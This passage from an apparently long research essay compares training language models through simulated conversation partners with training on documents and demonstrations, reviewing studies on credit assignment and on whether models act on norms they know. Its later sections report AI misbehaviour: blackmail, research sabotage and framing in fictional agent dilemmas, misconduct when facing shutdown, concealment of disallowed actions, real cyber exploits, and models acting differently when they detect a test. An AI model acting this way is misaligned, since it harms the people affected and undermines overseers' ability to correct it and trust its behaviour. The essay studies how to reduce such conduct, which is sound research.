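Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B first with SFT on the best-ranked responses from simulated conversations, then with offline DPO on preference pairs from the same conversations, and finally with online GRPO. Scores are out of 100 and measure how many of their wishes users discovered within five turns, excluding wishes that every model or no model uncovered.

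| Training | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Prompt only | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| SFT | 34.9 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
| DPO | 42.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44.0 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to offer options or ask questions almost all the time. In creative writing, 43% of its three-turn sequences consisted entirely of such turns, while in 91% of the untrained model's sequences, every turn was a single finished piece. Neither habit works well, because users often need to see one option developed before they can tell more specifically what they want.

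DPO corrected this in both writing tasks, plausibly because SFT used only the winning responses, while the DPO pairs also included cases where offering more options had lost. Kim and colleagues took the pairs from conversations they had already generated, so the correction needed no new interaction. GRPO then added only 1.2 and 0.7 points. In drawing, DPO after SFT lowered the score by 6.3 points, and GRPO raised it again to slightly below the score of SFT alone. No single training recipe was best for every task, although the reward was the same.

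CollabLLM, one of the baselines, did slightly worse than the untrained Llama model in all three tasks. It had learned to ask clarifying questions, which these users couldn't answer. The credit a question receives therefore depends on the simulated user, and a habit that helped with one kind of user may be useless with another.

Kim and colleagues also tested the model trained entirely offline, with SFT and then DPO, in a study of 75 people, about 25 per model. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. With groups this small, the gap between the trained and untrained models is one person, but the trained model also saved time.

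### Judging a turn with hindsight

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) used social conversations from SOTOPIA in which GPT models played both characters. GPT-4o, acting as judge, read each finished conversation and gave every turn a contribution score between 0 and 1. A turn's reward was this score multiplied by the rating for reaching the goal. Yu and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict each turn's reward from only the conversation up to that turn.

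The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first with SFT on GPT-4o's conversations and then with GRPO. They split conversations into single turns and rewarded each new response with the reward model's score. The partner's actual reaction to that response did not affect its reward, so any information about later consequences had to come through the reward model.

They compared several ways of dividing the final rating. The scores are for reaching goals on the hard tasks, out of 10.

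| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.76 |
| RL, every turn gets the full rating | 5.61 |
| RL, one chosen turn gets the full rating | 6.64 |
| RL, turns share the rating | 6.74 |
| RL, GPT-4o scores each turn separately | 7.21 |
| The same, with scores for relationships and knowledge added | 7.81 |

The first three ways of dividing the credit left the model no better than it was after SFT. In principle, even giving every turn the same rating should have worked, because a reward model that learns to predict the final rating from the conversation so far is a value function. There were probably too few conversations to average out the noise.

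The most informative test kept the same training procedure but changed how much of the conversation the judge could read. The model trained on the judge's labels scored 7.81 when the judge read the whole conversation, but 6.69, slightly below SFT alone, when it read only the conversation up to each turn.

Hindsight can also bias a judge, who may unfairly blame the question after learning that Mia left. The reward model reduces this problem because its input excludes later turns and it is trained with squared error, so its best prediction is the average label for similar situations. If the label for asking were simply the final rating, the reward model would learn to predict 0.84, which averages in Mia's occasional departures.

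GPT-4o's rating rose from 6.84 for SOTOPIA-π to 7.81 for the full SOTOPIA-RL method, while the human rating rose from 5.41 to 5.89. Adding relationships and knowledge to the reward accounted for 0.60 points of the gain in GPT-4o's rating but only 0.09 in the human rating. Yu and colleagues argue that the model did not merely exploit its judge, because the gains held with five judges and five partners. The human ratings also show an improvement, but suggest that it was about half as large as GPT-4o's ratings indicate.

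### Learning the value of a turn from imagined dialogues

Credit can also come from conversations in which one model writes both sides. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write complete dialogues for two tasks: teaching someone an AI concept and recommending holiday activities. The prompt described the person and specified whether the agent should succeed. GPT-3.5 then revised each dialogue so that, for example, the person didn't reveal their preferences too early.

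Hong and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on these dialogues in three ways: SFT on all of them, SFT on the successful ones, and offline RL with a learned value function. The value function works backwards from the end of each dialogue:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′)

Q is the value of response a at point s in the dialogue. The reward r is zero until the dialogue ends, s′ is the next point at which the agent speaks, and γ is a discount for delay. V(s′) is the value of the best response available there. The last response gets its value from the outcome, the one before it from the value of the last, and so on back to the start. The agent then chooses responses with probability proportional to

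π_LM(a | s) × exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

where π_LM is the language model's own probability and β controls how strongly the values change it.

Because V reflects the value of the best response rather than the average one, the method can combine parts of different dialogues. Suppose that in one dialogue the assistant asks about Tom's consent, Mia gets irritated, and the assistant responds clumsily. In another, Mia is irritated about something else and the assistant calms her down. No dialogue shows a question followed by a good recovery, but if the value function treats the two moments of irritation as similar, it can learn that asking is worthwhile. SFT on successful dialogues would discard the first dialogue, so the model would never learn to ask.

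Twelve people rated the agents from 1 to 5 on difficult situations, such as a student who overestimates their knowledge and then can't follow the explanation.

| Training on the same dialogues | Teaching, task success | Teaching, useful questions | Holidays, task success | Holidays, useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| SFT on successful ones | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
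| Offline RL | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

When the confused student said the explanation made no sense, the agent trained on successful dialogues rephrased it, while the offline RL agent asked what the student already knew. The test used only three conversation openings per task. The researchers played the difficult users themselves and chose situations where they expected RL to do better. They expected the methods to perform similarly in ordinary conversations.

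Even so, the experiment poses a problem for the third reply. Offline RL assigned credit across turns using a fixed file of scripts, and no simulated person ever reacted to the trained model. The results depended heavily on how the researchers used the file, as we would expect if the deflationary argument is right. The scripts can't correct GPT-3.5's errors about what makes a conversation succeed. If GPT-3.5 wrongly portrayed colleagues as never minding such announcements, the value function would learn the same mistake.

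### The partner's next message as evidence

A user's next message often shows whether the agent's previous turn helped. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a training signal for customer-service agents. A simulated user writes each message together with a private label for its reaction. Confirming something or providing requested information counts as +1, a vague reply as 0, and an objection or a request for clarification as −1. The method compares this score with the reactions at the same turn in other rollouts, then adds half of the result to the usual credit for the final outcome.

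The control used the same simulator, visible conversation, starting model and training method, but ignored the labels. Using the labels raised the average success rate over nine test domains and three training runs from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. In another test, with a single run of the smaller model, the success rate was 39.4% with the labels and 34.7% without them. Attaching each reaction to the wrong turn gave 33.9%, and randomising the reactions gave 32.7%.

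This is unusually direct evidence that a simulated partner's reactions can do more in training than provide context for the next response. The gains were largest in telephone support, where the user tries each instruction on a device and reports what happened. In one version of that test, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%, although its RL training had covered only airline and retail tasks. In two retail tests, the same model did slightly worse with the labels.

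The next message can also mislead, as when Mia is pleased with the finished update. Zhao and colleagues divide each signal by its standard deviation before combining them. For the starting assistant, the final ratings favour asking by 0.69, which becomes 1.85 after this division. The immediate ratings favour writing the update by 0.5, which becomes 2.5. If the immediate signal has a weight of 0.5, its gap counts for 1.25, so the assistant still learns to ask, but at any weight above about 0.74 it would learn to write the update. The researchers limit the weight to 0.5 so that the final outcome stays dominant.

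### Credit as a label in a file

The deflationary answer to the third reply is that credit, once computed, is just a number attached to text. This number determines which response DPO treats as chosen, how much weight a policy gradient gives a turn, and which turns SFT keeps, but the update doesn't depend on how the number was computed.

The experiments largely support this answer. In CollabLLM's document-editing task, offline DPO on saved MR labels achieved most of the improvement that online DPO did. DiscoverLLM's version for human users was never trained online, and Hong and colleagues assigned credit without a live partner.

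Judgement alone may not be enough to obtain the labels. In SOTOPIA-RL, GPT-4o was a much worse judge before it read how a conversation continued, even though GPT models had written the continuation. A model may be able to simulate the consequences of a remark step by step but not foresee them when asked for a score. If so, simulating the conversation adds information that the same model would not supply as a judge. CollabLLM's file for document editing contains 2,303 turns. With at least two responses per turn and three continuations per response, its labels took about 14,000 simulated continuations.

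These labels also go out of date, because the value of a response depends on what the assistant will do next. When the assistant asks 20% of the time, asking leads to a final rating 0.55 above the average. Once it asks 93% of the time, the average has risen to 0.79, and asking leads to a rating only 0.05 above it. A saved weight of +0.55 would then be about eleven times too large.

In other cases, even the preferred response can change. Suppose the assistant could also leave Tom out of the update, for a safe final rating of 0.6. If it usually ignores Tom's answer after asking for his consent, asking might average only 0.4, and the saved pair would list leaving him out as the preferred response. After the assistant learns to respect his answer, asking averages 0.84, but the saved pair still lists leaving him out as preferred.

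CollabLLM's offline labels had a related problem from the start. Wu and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o playing the assistant, so a question's credit depended on how well GPT-4o used the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on these labels, might use it less well. The online versions avoided this mismatch by having the model continue its own conversations.

Another remedy is to update the source of the credit during training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a reward model alongside the policy, using only the final outcomes of new conversations. A turn's score R_k is the sum, over its tokens, of β log(π_φ/π_ref), where π_φ is the reward model and π_ref a fixed reference copy. In the version that usually worked best, turn k receives this share of the final reward:

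exp(R_k/η) / Σ_j exp(R_j/η)

The sum runs over all the assistant's turns in the conversation. A small η gives nearly all the credit to one turn, and a large η divides it almost equally.

| Credit, with GRPO | Mathematics tutoring, accuracy | Document writing, BLEU | Medical advice, diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for every turn | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Fixed language-model judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
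| Reward model updated during training | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

The updated reward model did best on all three tasks, but it clearly beat the fixed judge only in medical advice. Unlike the judge, it also learned from the outcomes of these tasks, so the result can't be attributed only to the model being kept up to date.

A direct test of whether labels need to be fresh would use a fixed set of conversations and candidate responses. One model would train on them with the original labels. For a second model, researchers would rerun the simulated continuations every few hundred updates and replace only the labels. If the two models performed equally well, a developer could compute the credit once before training and would not need the simulated partner during training.

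## Knowing a norm and acting on it

Stable Alignment was meant to make models follow social norms, but most later work with simulated partners has measured other things, such as task completion or user satisfaction. SOTOPIA-π, for example, chose its training conversations by how well a character had achieved its goal, not by whether it had respected social rules. Defenders of simulated interaction can accept much of the deflationary argument and still hold that models learn what a norm requires from examples but learn to follow it through interaction. If they are right, an assistant trained on a dataset and one trained in a simulation could give the same answers to questions about Tom's privacy but treat Tom differently.

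### Measuring the two separately

A model *knows* a norm if it correctly answers questions about it, such as whether an assistant may announce a colleague's medical leave without asking him. It *follows* the norm if it complies when doing so has a downside and nobody has mentioned the norm. Mia's request tests whether the assistant follows the norm, because asking about consent lowers her immediate rating from 0.9 to 0.4 and she doesn't mention privacy. If the prompt told the assistant to respect people's privacy, the test would measure whether it obeys an instruction.

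Suppose a developer describes a hundred such requests to the starting assistant, and for 95 of them it correctly says that it should ask first. When users make the same requests, it asks first in only 20 cases. In at least 75 cases, then, the assistant can identify the right action but doesn't take it.

A test of whether an assistant follows a norm also needs cases where the norm doesn't apply. Without them, an assistant that asks for consent before every message would score 100%, even though it would ask when Tom has already told the whole team.

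The standard losses don't ensure that knowledge and conduct improve together. "You should ask Tom first" is a response to a question about privacy, while "Has Tom agreed to this?" is a response to Mia. Training that makes one more likely affects the other only because both depend on the same parameters. Similarly, using reinforcement learning to reward the assistant for asking about Tom's leave doesn't guarantee that it will ask before announcing someone's pregnancy.

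Lack of knowledge is seldom the problem with familiar norms. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recounts that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values, and that models have since gained much of that understanding from human text. The practical value of simulated interaction therefore depends mainly on whether it changes what models do.

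### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tests whether the actions models choose match the values they state. The researchers combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as health or religion, and 56 values from a standard psychological list into 7,392 cases. In each case, a model first rated how far it agreed with the value. In a separate prompt, it chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each prompt.

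| Model | Endorsed the value, chose the action against it | Rejected the value, chose the action for it | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

The paper's main "alignment rate" makes the gap between models' statements and choices look much larger. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18 out of 1, although its statements and choices matched in 81% of cases. The rate is an F1 score, which here gives credit only when a model rejects a value in both its statement and its choice, and models rejected just 20% to 30% of values.

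Some of the mismatches may come from the test itself. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of the actions, they judged 88% correct, so the error rate is about as large as the gap the study reports. In one case counted as a mismatch, a model had rejected "social power" and then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. But a manager who dislikes dominating people might well do the same.

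The choices also have no consequences for the models. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice between two options simplifies real decisions and that they did not test behaviour in dialogue. Their study shows that models answer two kinds of written question inconsistently, but it does not show that models break norms they know.

### Correct calculations and wrong choices

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer gap in a game with no social content. The model is in a room with several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around an unknown average, and it has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. In a good strategy called UCB (upper confidence bound), the player takes each button's average reward so far, adds an allowance for uncertainty that is larger the less often they have tried that button, and presses the button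 with the highest total.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this algorithm, calculate the totals and act on them. It correctly calculated which button to press in 87% of cases, but it pressed the right button in only 21% of those cases. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Here the model had written down the answer immediately before acting, so it can't simply have failed to notice what the strategy required. The temptation also resembles the one in Mia's conversation. Pressing a familiar button is likely to bring a reward now, just as writing the update brings a high immediate rating, while the better choice may bring a benefit only later.

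Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions with RL on their own written reasoning and the rewards they earned, and both models earned more. With ten buttons, the smaller model tried 40% of them before training and about half afterward, or about 70% when each untried button carried a one-point bonus. The researchers conclude that RL narrows the gap between knowing and doing. However, they had measured that gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, so the evidence for narrowing is that the smaller models explored and earned more.

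The same paper reports a result that favours the deflationary side. SFT on 32,000 recorded games played by the UCB algorithm produced models that performed about as well as the algorithm, whether or not the recordings included written reasoning. Models trained with RL improved but still explored too little. So training on fixed recordings closed the gap at least as well as practice did, in a game where a near-perfect expert was available to record.

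### Changing conduct without a simulated partner

The best evidence on norms comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies sometimes did serious wrong in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix this in Claude, using three of these dilemmas as tests. In each, the model acts as an autonomous agent and can advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These tests come close to measuring whether a model follows a norm, because an agent that behaves well may fail to reach its goal or be shut down.

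The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts of situations much like the tests, and in every transcript the assistant declined to do wrong. They then tried a dataset on a different subject, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much an automated defence system should be allowed to do without human approval.

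| Training data for SFT | Size in tokens | Misconduct, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, in Claude's ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, in responses written under extra ethical instructions | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

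Claude wrote the responses with the extra instructions, such as to be honest and open, in its prompt, but they were removed before it was trained on those responses. Claude behaved acceptably in both sets of transcripts, but it reasoned more about its ethical obligations when it had the instructions. That reasoning evidently accounts for much of the difference, which fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that networks generalise better when their training data includes explanations.

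The result also limits the argument for training on a model's own outputs. Claude's ordinary responses were its own and were correct, yet training on them helped least. But the researchers collected these responses before training, and the benefit of a model's own outputs was clearest when developers kept generating new ones during training.

The advice data worked only after Claude rewrote each answer, having reread it alongside the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting closely resembles the revision step in Constitutional AI, and no simulated person reacts to the model at any point.

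Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct, and the model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas like the tests had reduced misconduct on the tests but not in the audit, so it had mostly hidden the problem. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

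This complicates the defenders' claim. They would expect text about a norm to teach its content, and practice in situations where following it means giving something up to teach compliance. In Anthropic's experiments, training on advice about other people's problems changed behaviour more broadly than practice with examples of the right action. But the practice consisted of SFT on transcripts, so a defender could reply that the model had never experienced the consequences of its choices. The researchers report "similar effects" from RL on the same prompts, with rewards for good conduct, but they give no figures.

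### Documents and stories

The researchers went further and trained a model on text that contained no conversations with users. They generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The model was trained on this material before it had learned to act as an assistant, and then given ordinary chat training. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios.

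In these experiments, models that could recall more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and were less likely to blackmail. This doesn't show that knowing the constitution improved their conduct, because the models had trained on different amounts of text. The facts in a larger set of documents might have improved recall, and the many examples of good behaviour might have improved conduct.

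Even so, the trained models described different beliefs when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 still does this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model can evidently learn a norm as a fact about a character called Claude without fully applying it to itself.

Such changes can survive later reinforcement learning (RL). Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents, and then trained all four with RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The three kept their advantage. RL also worked better when the tasks were more varied. When the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chats, the model improved faster on the agent tests, even though it didn't need the tools in those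 chats.

A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program found a similar effect in models from another developer. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a team led by Chloe Li trained Alibaba's Qwen models on documents that discussed their intended values before training them on examples of good behaviour. When the models faced shutdown, the misconduct rate fell from 54% to 7% for one model and from 68% to 5% for another. With deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers, the rates were 14% and 48%.

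Li's team also showed that documents can change what a model learns from examples. They trained two copies of a model on identical statements of preference for certain cheeses. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy then favoured pro-American policies, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. If the same is true of privacy, how the assistant handles information about a colleague's pregnancy or pay may depend on the reason it has learned for asking about Tom's leave. A written explanation can supply this reason directly, whereas in a simulation the assistant has to infer it from how Tom complains.

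### How widely the changes apply

Another Anthropic team gave a less encouraging assessment seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to hide actions that were not allowed.

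The two accounts agree about narrow training, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test fixed little else. They disagree, at least in emphasis, about whether broader training solves the problem. Anthropic has used its broader methods in every released model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the recent incidents probably involved some models trained this way. The successes in *Teaching Claude Why* come from three fictional scenarios and an automated audit, mostly with older models. Lindsey describes a wider range of behaviour in newer models, so the pessimistic assessment is the better guide to how models behave in use.

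That assessment does not favour simulated interaction, though. Anthropic trains its models with SFT, documents and a lot of RL, including RL in which the model acts over many steps. If alignment training as a whole generalises poorly, that includes practice with consequences.

Training can carry over well when researchers know exactly which failure they want to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten failures already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. Norms like the one about Tom's leave rarely have one.

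The simulated-partner experiments provide little evidence of their own about norms in unfamiliar situations. In the strongest case of conduct learned from reactions, Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on users' ratings, and it learned to encourage gambling and drug use. This shows that repeated interaction can change a model's conduct a great deal, even against what it has learned about acceptable behaviour. A simulation could presumably teach good conduct in the same way if the partners rewarded it, but the experiment gives no reason to think that such conduct would carry over to unfamiliar situations better than conduct learned from documents.

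### Teaching one norm in several ways

None of the studies discussed here teaches the same norm by documents or demonstrations and by simulated interaction, then tests the resulting models in situations that neither had met. Such an experiment would be feasible with current methods. Copies of one starting model would train in four ways:

| Training | Material | Does anyone react to the model? |
|---|---|---|
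| Documents | Texts that explain the norm and the reasons for it | No |
| Demonstrations | Transcripts of an assistant that follows the norm and gives its reasons | No |
| Scored responses | The model's own current responses to recorded conversations, rated by a judge | No |
| Simulated interaction | The model's own complete conversations with Mia and Tom, rated by the same judge | Yes |

Comparing the last two rows would isolate the effect of the partner's reactions, because both use online training on the model's own responses. The document writer, the transcript writer, the judge and the models playing Mia and Tom should all use the same written statement of the norm. Otherwise one method might do better only because its training data or feedback drew on more information about the norm. Each method should also get the same amount of computing time, including the time spent generating data.

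Comparing the methods would require at least two norms. Ordinary text already covers medical privacy, so training on it mostly tests whether the model's conduct changes. An invented rule, like the arbitrary ones in NormGym, would also test whether each method can teach the norm's content.

The researchers would then ask the model direct questions to measure whether it knows the norm. Reading the model's written reasoning, as Schmied and colleagues did, is becoming less reliable, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. To measure whether the model follows the norm, they would put it in new situations, such as ones involving a colleague's pay or a shared calendar that reveals a hospital visit. They would gradually make complying harder, because two models that both comply under light pressure may differ when the pressure increases.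 For example, Mia might be mildly impatient in one version and threaten to stop using the assistant in another.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help compare training methods even if the exact compliance rates were wrong.

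If the defenders are right, the model trained by interaction should follow the norm more often than the other three, even when all four answer questions about it equally well, and adding more documents should not remove the difference. If a good mixture of documents and demonstrations does as well, the simulation was unnecessary for that norm. The documents and demonstrations must include reasons, because Anthropic's results suggest that examples of good conduct without reasons are a weak baseline. Interaction could outperform them and still be no better than the best available dataset.

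The experiment doesn't need to be very large. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% compliance with reasonable confidence takes about 300 test conversations per model. Each method would also need several training runs, because results can vary between runs, as they did in Wang and colleagues' tutoring experiment.
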